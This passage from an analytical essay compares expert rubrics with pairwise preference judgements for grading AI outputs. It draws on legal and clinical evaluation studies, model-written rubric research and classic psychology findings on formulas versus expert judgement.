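The team ran a second experiment to test how much length mattered. Twelve of the lawyers rejudged a total of 300 pairs they had seen before. The excellent answers were unchanged, but Claude had rewritten each weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

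To separate length from everything else, the analysis assumes that reversing the lengths reverses the effect of length and changes nothing else. With L for the part associated with length and Q for the rest,

before = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

so L is 13.3 points and Q is 7.0 points. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. With the lengths balanced, the win rate would be 57%, at which a majority of 17 lawyers would be right 72% of the time instead of 93%. The true share for length could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval for the remainder runs from 6% to 57% of the advantage.

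This result considerably weakens the case for comparisons, but it doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. Rewriting a typical intermediate answer at about three times its original length may have improved it by adding useful analysis. If so, the lawyers who changed their minds were right to do so, and the answer labeled "excellent" was no longer the better one. The team also didn't rerun the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so we don't know how much of the rubrics' smaller advantage also depends on length.

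Haste probably contributed. In half of the original pairs, the two answers differed by about 595 words or more. A lawyer reading 240 words a minute could read only about 460 words in the median comparison time, which is less than that difference, so many lawyers must have skimmed. Comparisons in the slower half of the evaluations matched the built-in order 71% of the time, against 65% in the faster half. A team that collects preferences should at least compare outputs of similar length, or check whether its judges simply prefer longer ones.

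### Language models as judges

The team also had eight language models judge the same material both ways, and all of them did better with comparisons. These are the win rates for five of them, with the lawyers' for reference:

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
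| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

This test does not show that Claude Opus 4.8 judges legal work better than the lawyers, since a word counter would beat it and an earlier Claude model wrote all the answers. For a team that wants a grader to stand in for its experts, agreement with those experts matters more. Comparisons also produced closer agreement with the lawyers than rubrics did, though the agreement was uneven. The average rank correlation between the lawyers' orderings and GPT-5.4's was 0.375 with comparisons and 0.200 with rubrics. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.611 with comparisons and 0.242 with rubrics.

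Four of the five models in the table did worse than guessing when they used the rubrics. For GPT-5.4, the cause is fairly clearly the deductions. Under the rubrics, an answer gains points for including what it should and loses them for errors and irrelevant material. From the intermediate level to the excellent one, GPT-5.4 awarded slightly more points (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 on average) but also deducted more (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers scored lowest. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 put excellent above intermediate in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing them made little difference for the lawyers. Longer answers give a grader more to find fault with, so length may have hurt the rubric scores while it helped the comparisons.

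### Were the rubrics good enough?

The team used existing rubrics from Harvey, which the lawyers who applied them had not helped write. Nobody had checked whether the rubrics could distinguish these answers. When the team compared two answers from different levels on a single criterion, both got the same points about three-quarters of the time. This isn't surprising if a criterion requires a particular fact. One task's rubric awards points for mentioning specific phrases from a witness's testimony, and a strong model given the right excerpts will probably include them at any of the three levels.

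Canvas Medical's acceptance test would have caught this problem, since it rejected any rubric that could not separate a clinician's best note from her worst. After pooling, the legal rubrics scored excellent outputs above intermediate ones in only 57% of tasks. JudgmentBench is therefore good evidence against applying an existing rubric to new outputs without testing it first, but much weaker evidence about rubrics that experts write and test on the outputs they will grade. The rubrics did mostly address the right qualities. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of 84 criteria matched one of the six in the prompt, usually completeness.

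The built-in order may also be a flawed standard. An answer counted as better because a model had been told to write a better one, and no lawyer confirmed the ranking answer by answer. The results by seniority give another reason for doubt. In comparisons, lawyers with four to seven years of experience matched the order 74% of the time, while those with 20 years or more matched it only 56%. If the order reflected real legal quality, and experts recognise quality, the most experienced lawyers should have matched it most often. Only seven lawyers were in the most senior group, so chance may explain some of the drop. These lawyers may also have cared less about length, or wanted something from a memo that the prompt didn't mention.

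### What the timings leave out

The 4.74 minutes for a rubric score is the time a lawyer took to apply an existing rubric. Writing the rubric would have taken additional time, so if lawyers do all the grading, comparisons save even more time than the table shows. But teams usually write rubrics for a machine to apply, and these timings are not evidence for or against reusing rubrics that way.

Comparisons also lose their speed advantage as the number of outputs grows. Three outputs make three pairs, but ten make 45. At the lawyers' pace, comparing every pair among ten outputs would take 86 minutes, while scoring each output once would take 47. The two methods take the same time at about six outputs. A team with more outputs can compare only some of the pairs and use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the rest, but the ranking will be less certain.

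The size of the work matters even more. OpenAI built GDPval, a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, around expert comparisons. The tasks call for work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files, and take a professional seven hours on average (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). For 220 of them, people from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, more than 30 times as long as the lawyers' median.

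### What a preference doesn't record

Supporters of rubrics reply that a preference doesn't show what was wrong with the losing output. If the physician prefers draft B to draft A, the engineers can't tell whether to fix the medication list or the layout, but they could tell from a failed criterion. Yang and colleagues accept this point and suggest reserving rubrics for cases where a team needs to know why an output failed.

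GDPval had its experts explain each choice in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the explanations by topic and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions. The team then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Writing down a reason adds little work for an expert who has already spent an hour reading, and it can reveal faults that no rubric author had thought of.

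A win rate also ignores severity, because it counts a clumsy layout and a dangerous mistake as one loss each. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A hospital would care far more about those failures than about the overall win rate. The physician can give dangerous mistakes more weight in a rubric, but in a comparison she can only vote against the draft.

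Comparing outputs against a professional's work solves the missing pass mark, because a win means the output was better than what a competent person produced. It also avoids the bunching that made Hyperscribe's later versions hard to tell apart. Once models regularly beat the professionals, the team can use a stronger model's work as the new baseline.

### New outputs need new judgements

The harder objection is that old preferences don't grade new outputs. In GDPval, each model attempted the 220 tasks three times and three experts judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At over an hour each, these would take one person roughly a full working year, and every new model requires the same work again. Snorkel AI's *GDPval*, an overview of the test from a company that supplies expert-made data, adds that the people who wrote the tasks also wrote detailed scoring rubrics.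 So even a test built on comparisons used some of its experts' time for rubrics.

OpenAI tried to reduce the cost with an automated grader that imitates the experts' comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Two judges choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the grader reached roughly three-quarters of the agreement that experts achieve beyond chance. It also agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

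*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce for the energy they use, takes its tasks from GDPval but uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, to make the comparisons instead of human experts. The model's judgments matched those of experts in 23 of 32 cases, or 72%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%, too wide a range to show whether the model can replace the experts. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points either way would take about 300 expert comparisons.

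## The case for letting models draft rubrics and experts check them

A third option is for the physician to spend the 100 hours checking rubrics that a model drafts. OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics for Canvas Medical's cases at about two cents each, compared with at least $29.50 for a clinician's. A model can read a transcript in seconds and list the medications, findings and follow-up plans that a note should contain. Supporters conclude that experts should add only what the model lacks, such as a sense of which omissions are dangerous and which details don't matter.

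At the Canvas clinicians' pace of 17.7 minutes per rubric, the physician could write about 340 rubrics in her 100 hours. If correcting a draft took her six minutes, she could finish 1,000. The extra rubrics help only if she notices what is wrong with the drafts, and a missing criterion is hard to notice. A model might draft fifteen sensible criteria for the woman with the cough but none about invented allergies. If the physician approved all fifteen, draft C would still get full marks.

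### Starting from an expert's answer

The simplest method is to give the model an answer an expert has already written. If the physician writes an ideal note for the consultation, the model can turn each statement in it into a criterion. But the draft rubric will also include accidental features of her note. If she put the smoking history before the medications, the model may add a criterion requiring that order.

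XpertBench (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance test of 1,346 tasks in fields such as finance, law and medicine, combines this method with expert editing. Experts submitted tasks from their own work, each with a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric from the task and the answer. The task's contributor or another expert then developed the draft into a final list, usually of 15 to 40 criteria that a grader can mark true or false. Experts rated each criterion as essential, important or optional and gave it a weight from 1 to 10. At least one more expert in the same field reviewed every rubric and sent faulty criteria back for revision, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

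The model did only a small part of this work. Experts still wrote the tasks and reference answers, set the weights and reviewed each other's criteria. *Xpertbench* credits the drafts with "reducing manual effort", but experts also had to show the automated grader how to apply each rubric. They marked a baseline model's answer criterion by criterion and explained every verdict, and senior experts reviewed their marks. This step, rather than the drafting, limited the test, because it took so much labour that the team did it for only a subset of 245 tasks and ran its main evaluation on those.

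### Turning labels into criteria

A model can also infer a rubric from an expert's labels. The model receives the transcript, drafts A and B, and the physician's preference for B, then lists criteria that would explain her choice. She judges outputs, which she does well, and the team still gets a rubric for grading later drafts. This method can uncover criteria she would not have thought to write. If she rejects draft C, for example, the model may infer that a note must not record an allergy nobody mentioned.

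In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of rubrics this way. A language model reads a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. It then writes "hard rules", which come from explicit instructions in the prompt, and "principles", which describe broader qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model judges the pair again using the new rubric, and the team discards the rubric if the verdict contradicts the original label.

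The surviving rubrics served as training data for two small models, one that writes criteria from a prompt alone and one that applies them. On a set of public tests, the two together averaged 70.1% at picking the better answer, compared with 61.7% for the best existing judge of similar size. Qwen-3-8B, the model both were trained from, scored 57.7% when it wrote and applied its own rubrics.

The filter has the same weakness as Canvas Medical's acceptance test. If draft B is also shorter than draft A, a criterion that rewards short notes would reproduce the physician's choice just as well as one about lisinopril, so it would pass. One label isn't enough to tell which criterion reflects her reason, so she would have to label many varied notes or add a line explaining each choice.

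In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to tie the criteria to real differences between the answers. Their model first examines each answer on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logical consistency, and must quote the passages that support each finding. It then writes a short rubric that explains why one answer won. In one example, a model judging without a rubric preferred a long executive summary that broke off mid-sentence. The new rubric required a complete summary, which reversed the verdict.

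This method averaged 85.8% accuracy on three public tests, compared with 79.0% for rubrics written in one step and 76.4% for judging with no rubric. It also needed little training data. Accuracy was 85.6% when the team trained the rubric writer on 1,000 examples, as many as the physician could label in her 100 hours, and 86.0% when it used 12,000.

However, the rubric writer in *CDRRM* sees both answers before it writes, so each new pair needs a new rubric. This gives up the fixed standard that made rubrics attractive. The rubric writer in *OpenRubrics* needs only the prompt, so a team can reuse its rubric for every later answer to that prompt.

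Physicians and scientists also didn't rank the medical and scientific answers in these experiments. Liu, Xu and colleagues had several language models write the answers and two automated reward models rank them, and Liu, Yang and colleagues drew on the same collection. The resulting rubrics therefore explain the reward models' preferences. The method should work at least as well with a physician's labels if her choices are consistent, but these experiments didn't test that.

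### Learning from finished expert work

Experts have already produced a lot of good work in their jobs, and a model can learn criteria from that too. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section at a time from research papers and had language models write replacements of similar length. They then had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the replacements with the originals. Without a rubric, these graders chose the replacement in 64% to 85% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which one judged. With rubrics produced from instructions GPT-5.6 had drafted, the replacement scored higher every time.

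The first rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section ought to mention, so they rewarded a miniature version of the whole paper and penalised human authors for leaving things out. Li and colleagues improved the instructions for writing rubrics over several rounds, using only eight papers. In each round, they showed another model where the rubrics had ranked the human section too low, and it proposed a revision. The final rubrics rewarded careful selection and concision over coverage. On five other papers held back for testing, the human sections went from 4.2 points behind the model's to 2.76 points ahead.

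This method assumes that the published section is better than the model's. A model told to widen the gap between them could succeed by learning which habits give away a human author, even though the team asked it to rely on quality. A small blind test offers some reassurance. The researchers compared sections for their own papers written by a model before and after training on the rubrics, and they preferred the trained model's sections 16 times to 2. In a similar test on stories, the count was 19 to 1. But the judges had designed the method, and they compared only model outputs, so the tests don't establish that the human originals were better. A hospital that wanted to learn from its archive would first need a physician to pick out the good notes, because busy doctors also sign bad ones.

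### How far model-written rubrics fall short

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human and model-written rubrics in *RubricBench*. They assembled 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human label for the better answer. General chat makes up more than a third of the pairs, and the rest cover coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. For each prompt, people wrote a rubric, usually of four to six yes-or-no criteria, without seeing the answers. Language models then judged each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote, and with the human one.

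| Model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Writing a rubric first helped every model, but most gained only a few points. Switching to the human rubric added another 22 to 28 points. Better models gained almost as much from the switch as weaker ones, so general progress in language models had done little to close the gap.

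Using a person instead of the automated grader doesn't make up for a poor rubric. Two people with experience in evaluating language models judged 100 of the pairs using both kinds of rubric. They picked the better answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's.

Sampling more rubrics from the models didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed around 57%. Having the models revise their own rubrics made almost no difference. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubrics, and 85.3% with eight.

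Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves. They counted a human criterion as recovered only if a model had written one that would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Five published methods for generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria. The best method started from broad criteria that people had chosen.

Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. The paper calls these "hallucinated", which is too harsh, because if a model writes 15 distinct criteria and the human rubric has five, at least ten must go unmatched even if all 15 are sensible. The human criteria that the models missed are a bigger problem.

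One example shows how a missing criterion can reverse a verdict. A user asks for a Java program that converts database queries from SQL into the form used by MongoDB, a different kind of database, and wants it to handle every case, which isn't realistic. The human rubric requires the answer to say so, define which queries it will support, and provide code for those. The model's rubric treats "all cases" as a real requirement and also requires a specific software library and design that the user didn't request. One of the two answers claims to cover everything with crude pattern matching. The other explains that the full task isn't feasible and offers a limited converter. The human rubric favours the second answer, which is honest, while the model's rubric favours the first, which is misleading.

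The gap was widest on safety prompts, where the right response is often to refuse. Gemini 3 Flash judged 25% of those pairs correctly with its own rubrics and 91% with the human ones. A rubric that lists what a complete answer should contain penalizes a response that rightly refuses to give one. The same thing could happen with clinical notes. If nobody listened to the patient's chest during the consultation, a model-written criterion requiring chest findings would reward a draft that made them up.

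### Why the gap may be smaller in practice

Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of answers that mislead graders. They looked for complicated prompts, for pairs in which the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident, and for pairs that led automated graders into faulty reasoning. That selection is why DeepSeek-v3.2 did worse than guessing when it had no rubric. Model-written rubrics tend to reward answers that look thorough, so these pairs test their main weakness. The gap should be narrower on an ordinary batch of outputs.

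The study also compares finished human rubrics with a model's first drafts. Two people independently wrote criteria for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged them and kept only those that reflected a consensus. The team then checked the rubrics for contradictions and tried some of them on further answers. In one experiment the models revised their rubrics, but they had no new information and no label to check the revisions against.

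The study also doesn't measure the value of professional knowledge. Its nine annotators were practitioners familiar with the subjects and doctoral students in computer science or related fields, and Zhang and colleagues don't identify any as physicians or lawyers. The gap could be wider in medicine, because a physician knows which omissions are dangerous, or narrower, because a model can find much of what belongs in a clinical note in the transcript.

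Most importantly, nobody in the study corrected a model's draft, which is what supporters of this approach want experts to do. But two human criteria were worth more than any number of model-written ones, which suggests that the physician should write down the two or three that matter most to her before she opens the draft. The model can then fill in the routine ones. If she reads the draft first, she is likely to spend her time on the criteria in front of her and overlook what is missing.

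### How the Canvas Medical result fits

For the last three versions of Hyperscribe, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's rubric at least as well as a second clinician's did. This is compatible with a gap of more than 20 points because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues tested whether grading with a rubric identifies the better of two answers. Canvas Medical tested whether two rubrics rank notes in a similar order, which can happen because both rubrics miss the same problems.

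The human standard was also easier for a model to match at Canvas Medical, because two clinicians' rubrics agreed only moderately with each other. In *RubricBench*, the models were compared with a merged rubric that had lost its more idiosyncratic criteria. The model o3 also worked from the conversation and the patient's record, while the models in *RubricBench* had only a prompt and had to guess its unstated requirements.

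The overall gap between human and model rubrics also depends on the mix of outputs. Suppose 10% of a team's pairs are deceptive, and on those the human rubrics are right 84% of the time and the model's 60%. On the other 90%, the human rubrics are right 80% of the time and the model's 78%. Overall, the human rubrics would be right 80.4% of the time and the model's 76.2%. The gap is 24 points on the deceptive pairs but only about four overall, and a team might well accept four points to save money. But in the deceptive pairs a polished note hides a serious mistake, so a hospital should measure accuracy on them separately.

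### Giving the model more to work with

Studies from late 2026 suggest that model-written rubrics get much better when the model has more context and its work is checked against outside judgements. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had a language model explore a project's code before writing criteria for a proposed fix. A second model used the criteria to score 7,291 attempted fixes from fifteen systems, and the researchers compared the scores with the results of the project's tests. When one attempt at a task passed and another failed, the passing one scored higher about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. The rubrics typically cost 25 cents each, and no expert wrote any of the criteria.

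The method still relied heavily on outside judgements. The researchers used test results to tune the instructions for writing rubrics, although the method did just as well on tasks they left out of the tuning. Clinical notes have no such tests, so a hospital would have to tune its instructions on the physician's labels, and she would still be supplying the judgement.

Refining a rubric without human labels helps less. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer wording made automated graders agree more with one another but not with people. *RubricWorld* (2026) instead keeps a model's proposed edit only if it passes a check on separate answers that people have already scored. The method tracks both the verdicts an edit corrects and the ones it makes wrong. This matters because a strict new criterion on allergies might catch draft C but also fail notes that record a real allergy.

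*Rubricon* (2026) improves draft rubrics without new labels. It tests them on sample answers, keeps those that separate the answers well, fills gaps in coverage and removes misleading criteria. This produced better rubrics than simply asking a model to write them. *Rubricon* still recommends that experts always review the result, partly because mistakes become subtler as models improve.

In *APTER* (2026), experts set the general criteria, and language models use them to draft a rubric for each question. Experts then review cases where they disagree with the automated grader and decide whether the fault lies in the answer, the grader's verdict, the rubric or the general criteria. A flaw in the general criteria can affect every rubric drafted from them, so correcting it may save more time than editing hundreds of drafts.

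### How much time editing could save

*Rubricon* promises "enormous time-savings" from editing drafts instead of writing rubrics from scratch. The saving depends on how long the editing takes. At the Canvas clinicians' pace, a physician would need 29.5 hours to write rubrics for 100 consultations. If she can check and correct each draft in six minutes, she saves 19.5 hours, enough to label 195 notes. If each draft takes 15 minutes, she saves 4.5 hours.

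Much of the work remains when a model writes the draft, because the physician still has to read the transcript and the patient's record to tell what the draft has left out. If reading takes half of the 17.7 minutes, editing a draft instead of writing one can save at most the other half. The Canvas figure also doesn't measure only writing from scratch, since clinicians could start from a prefilled rubric.

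A team can measure its own time savings in about a day. The physician writes ten rubrics from scratch and edits ten model drafts for other consultations, while someone times both tasks. Before she edits, a colleague removes one important criterion from each of five drafts without telling her which. If she restores only one or two of the five, she is accepting the drafts too readily, and a short editing time doesn't count in favor of editing. The team then uses both sets of rubrics to grade notes she has already labelled. If grades from the edited rubrics match her labels about as often as grades from the rubrics she wrote herself, she can edit drafts for the remaining consultations.

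## How far expert judgement can be written down

Supporters of rubrics and supporters of direct judgement disagree about how much an expert leaves out when she puts her standards into words.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, held that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say which features gave it away. Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. Applied to rubrics, his idea leads to the following argument:

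1. Experts judge work partly by features they can't name.
2. A rubric contains only what its authors can put into words.
3. A grader that applies the rubric has no other access to the experts' standards.
4. The grader will therefore go wrong whenever an unnamed feature decides whether the work is good.

The physician's rubric missed the invented penicillin allergy because she forgot to cover allergies, not because her knowledge was tacit. She could have written that criterion in ten seconds if she had thought of it. Seeing more notes would fix this kind of omission, but it wouldn't help her describe a feature that can't be put into words. The grader may also share some of her standards without the rubric, because it is a language model trained on a great deal of medical text.

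The argument also assumes that experts judge better because they sense features they can't name. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1950s and have found little support for it.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas made predictions from the same kind of numerical information, and the formulas did better. Twenty-five years later, Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found no study in which clinicians had beaten a formula that used the same inputs. In one of his own examples, the admissions committee's ratings of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that teaching staff later gave them. A formula using exam scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college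 reached 0.38 with fitted weights and 0.48 with equal weights.

The exact gap is uncertain because Dawes had comparable committee ratings for only 23 of the students. The comparison also covers only admitted applicants, which tends to make the committee look worse than it was.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, ran a test closer to rubric writing, because he derived his formulas from the experts' own ratings. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic each patient seemed. All the patients already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 test scales that best reproduced their ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then checked both the psychologists' ratings and the formulas against the diagnoses.

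| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula based on known diagnoses | 0.44 |

The copy did slightly better than the original because it was consistent. People get tired or distracted, and they may rate the same profile differently on another day. Goldberg used an equation that separates this inconsistency from any insight the formula leaves out:

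psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Here

- G is how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with the best formula for predicting the diagnosis,
- Rₑ is how well that best formula predicts the diagnosis,
- Rₛ is how well the psychologist's formula predicts the psychologist's own ratings, and
- C is how far the part of the ratings that the formula misses matches the part of the diagnosis that the best formula misses.

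Valuable tacit knowledge should show up in C, since a psychologist might recognise a telling combination of scores that no weighted sum can express. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist keeps 77% of that, or 0.24, and gains 0.05 from the second term, for a total of 0.29 (Goldberg gives 0.28, a difference due to rounding). Departing from the formula therefore lowered the psychologist's accuracy by 0.07 and added back only 0.05.

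The psychologists knew something that the formula missed, but their inconsistency outweighed it. Averaging all 29 psychologists' judgements cancelled much of the inconsistency and kept the insight. The average was therefore slightly more accurate than the formula fitted to it (0.35 against 0.33), but few teams could afford 29 physicians for every note.

Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The doctors' overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had coded did.

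### What the formulas show about rubrics

A rubric score is a weighted sum of features that an expert has chosen, so these results support the scoring formula. The team could set the weights by fitting them to the physician's labels on a set of notes, as Goldberg did with the psychologists' ratings. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations for each variable before they outperform equal ones. A rubric with four criteria would therefore need 60 to 80 labelled notes, and one with fifteen would need 225 to 300.

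Equal weights are riskier for rubrics than for student admissions. Exam scores and grades are both rough signs of ability, so a formula can let one offset the other without much harm. But a rubric may have to weigh a dangerous error against a missing follow-up date. In the running example, equal weights put draft A above draft B even though draft A's medication list is false.

The more serious difference is in who records the features. In the Hodgkin's study, doctors looked at every biopsy and recorded its features, which is the part experts do well. The psychological studies offer no evidence that an automated grader can do this.

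These studies also gave experts little chance to notice something unexpected, as a physician can when she reads a note. Goldberg's psychologists saw only the 11 scales that the formula used. A weighted sum also works best when each feature counts in the same direction regardless of the others. For example, telling a patient when to come back usually improves a note, but not if the plan sends her straight to hospital.

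Finally, the formulas predicted an outcome, such as a diagnosis or a survival time. A clinical note has no such outcome, so although a rubric can be more consistent than the physician, it's hard to show that it is more correct.

Experts don't always agree on the features either. According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors who write checklists for medical exams often disagree about what to include and how much each item should count. They disagree most about physical examinations, where tradition and place of training influence opinion.

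### When checklists mark down experienced doctors

These exams, known as OSCEs, offer a more direct test of written criteria. Candidates move through a series of stations, often interviewing or examining an actor who plays a patient. An examiner scores each performance with a checklist, an overall rating or both.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) found that experienced doctors could score below trainees on checklists, while overall ratings did not show this reversal. The tacit knowledge argument predicts this, since examiners could see expertise that the checklist missed. A simpler explanation is that the checklists counted the questions doctors asked, and experienced doctors may need fewer to reach a diagnosis.

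If so, a better checklist might count something else. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) filmed 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians, each interviewing two simulated patients for 15 minutes, and classified everything the interviewers said. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the physicians', but only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. The researchers concluded that expert interviewing was too subtle to count and classify. With 14 people per group, though, they could easily have missed real differences. They also recorded only the type of each utterance, so a shrewd question counted the same as a pointless one.

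The original finding became doctrine in medical education, though it rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. Wood and Pugh tested it on 27 stations, with internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Only one station had overall ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that didn't. At 13 stations, both rose equally. This is strong evidence that checklists can track progress during training, but because all the candidates were residents, it doesn't rule out that checklists underrate doctors who have practised for twenty years.

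Checklists can also capture the skill of fully trained specialists in a more technical task. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound, the median checklist score was 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. Checklist scores correlated with overall ratings at 0.88. An ultrasound examination consists largely of steps and images that an examiner can see and check, while much of the skill in a psychiatric interview is choosing what to ask next.

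In pooled results from simulation-based assessments, raters agreed with each other about as closely when they used checklists (0.81) as when they gave overall ratings (0.78). Overall ratings were more consistent from one station to the next (0.80, compared with 0.69 for checklists). Examiners can also use the same rating scale for many tasks, whereas each task needs its own checklist.

Checklists have also changed since 1999. Homer, Fuller and colleagues, in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe a move from yes-or-no lists towards key features and items that can carry different weights. The physician's weighted rubric resembles these newer checklists. A rubric that just lists everything a note could mention is closer to the old ones, and would reward a thorough novice over an expert who knows what to leave out.

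### Criteria that change during grading

Experts may also be unable to state a standard until an output brings it to mind. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in nine developers who used language models in real products (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). The developers tested a tool called EvalGen on a model that picked out names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, which the developers could edit. They then marked some outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for automated checks that matched their marks.

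The developers kept revising their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some developers added a criterion after seeing a new kind of error, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two developers, for example, first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns.

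Developers could also agree on a written criterion but mean different things by it. All nine wanted no entities with hashtags. One meant that the model should ignore anything written as a hashtag, so "#Nike" should produce nothing. Another wanted the model to return "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character, and its results matched only the second developer's grades. Grading more outputs couldn't have fixed the check for the first developer, because every version the tool tried was based on the same misreading of the criterion.

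The study covered only nine developers working on tweets, so it can't show how much physicians' criteria would drift. But it weakens the tacit knowledge argument in one respect, because the developers could easily state many of the missing standards once an output brought them to mind. It also weakens the case for writing a rubric before looking at any outputs. One developer who had started with the criteria said everyone should have to look at 20 outputs first.

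Twenty notes is a reasonable start, but it won't reveal every fault. If a fault appears in 5% of notes, the chance of seeing it at least once in n notes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 23% for five notes, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. Canvas Medical's clinicians saw three to five notes before writing each rubric, so they would often have missed a fault this rare. At six minutes a note, the physician could judge 20 notes in two hours and 60 in six hours.

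Revising a criterion doesn't always improve it. The developers who relaxed the rule on proper nouns did so after seeing how often the model broke it. Similarly, a physician who has read thirty notes with small medication errors may start to accept such errors. She should record which note prompted each change and why, and regrade the earlier notes under the new criterion. Another physician who hasn't read those notes can tell her whether she has learned something or just lowered her standards.

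### What a Korean essay rubric rewarded

Even when a rubric includes qualities that are hard to define, those that are easy to define can dominate the score. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed the scores that three university students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four language models. On a rubric of 16 criteria worth 100 points in total, the models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the school students' averaged 53.44.

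Two formal criteria accounted for 8.19 points of that gap, or 44.7%. One was spelling and standard usage, for which every reader gave every model essay full marks. The other was a suitably formal style, for which the models got full marks in 70 of 72 ratings. The students had the highest averages for creative content and natural Korean phrasing, and tied with one of the models for creative expression.

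The evidence that the rubric missed what readers valued is weak. The models would still have led by about 10 points without the two formal criteria, because they also scored higher for evidence, organisation and most other aspects of the argument. Changing one weight would not have reversed the result either. Creative content was worth 10 points, and it would have had to be worth about 70 for the students to match the models' score.

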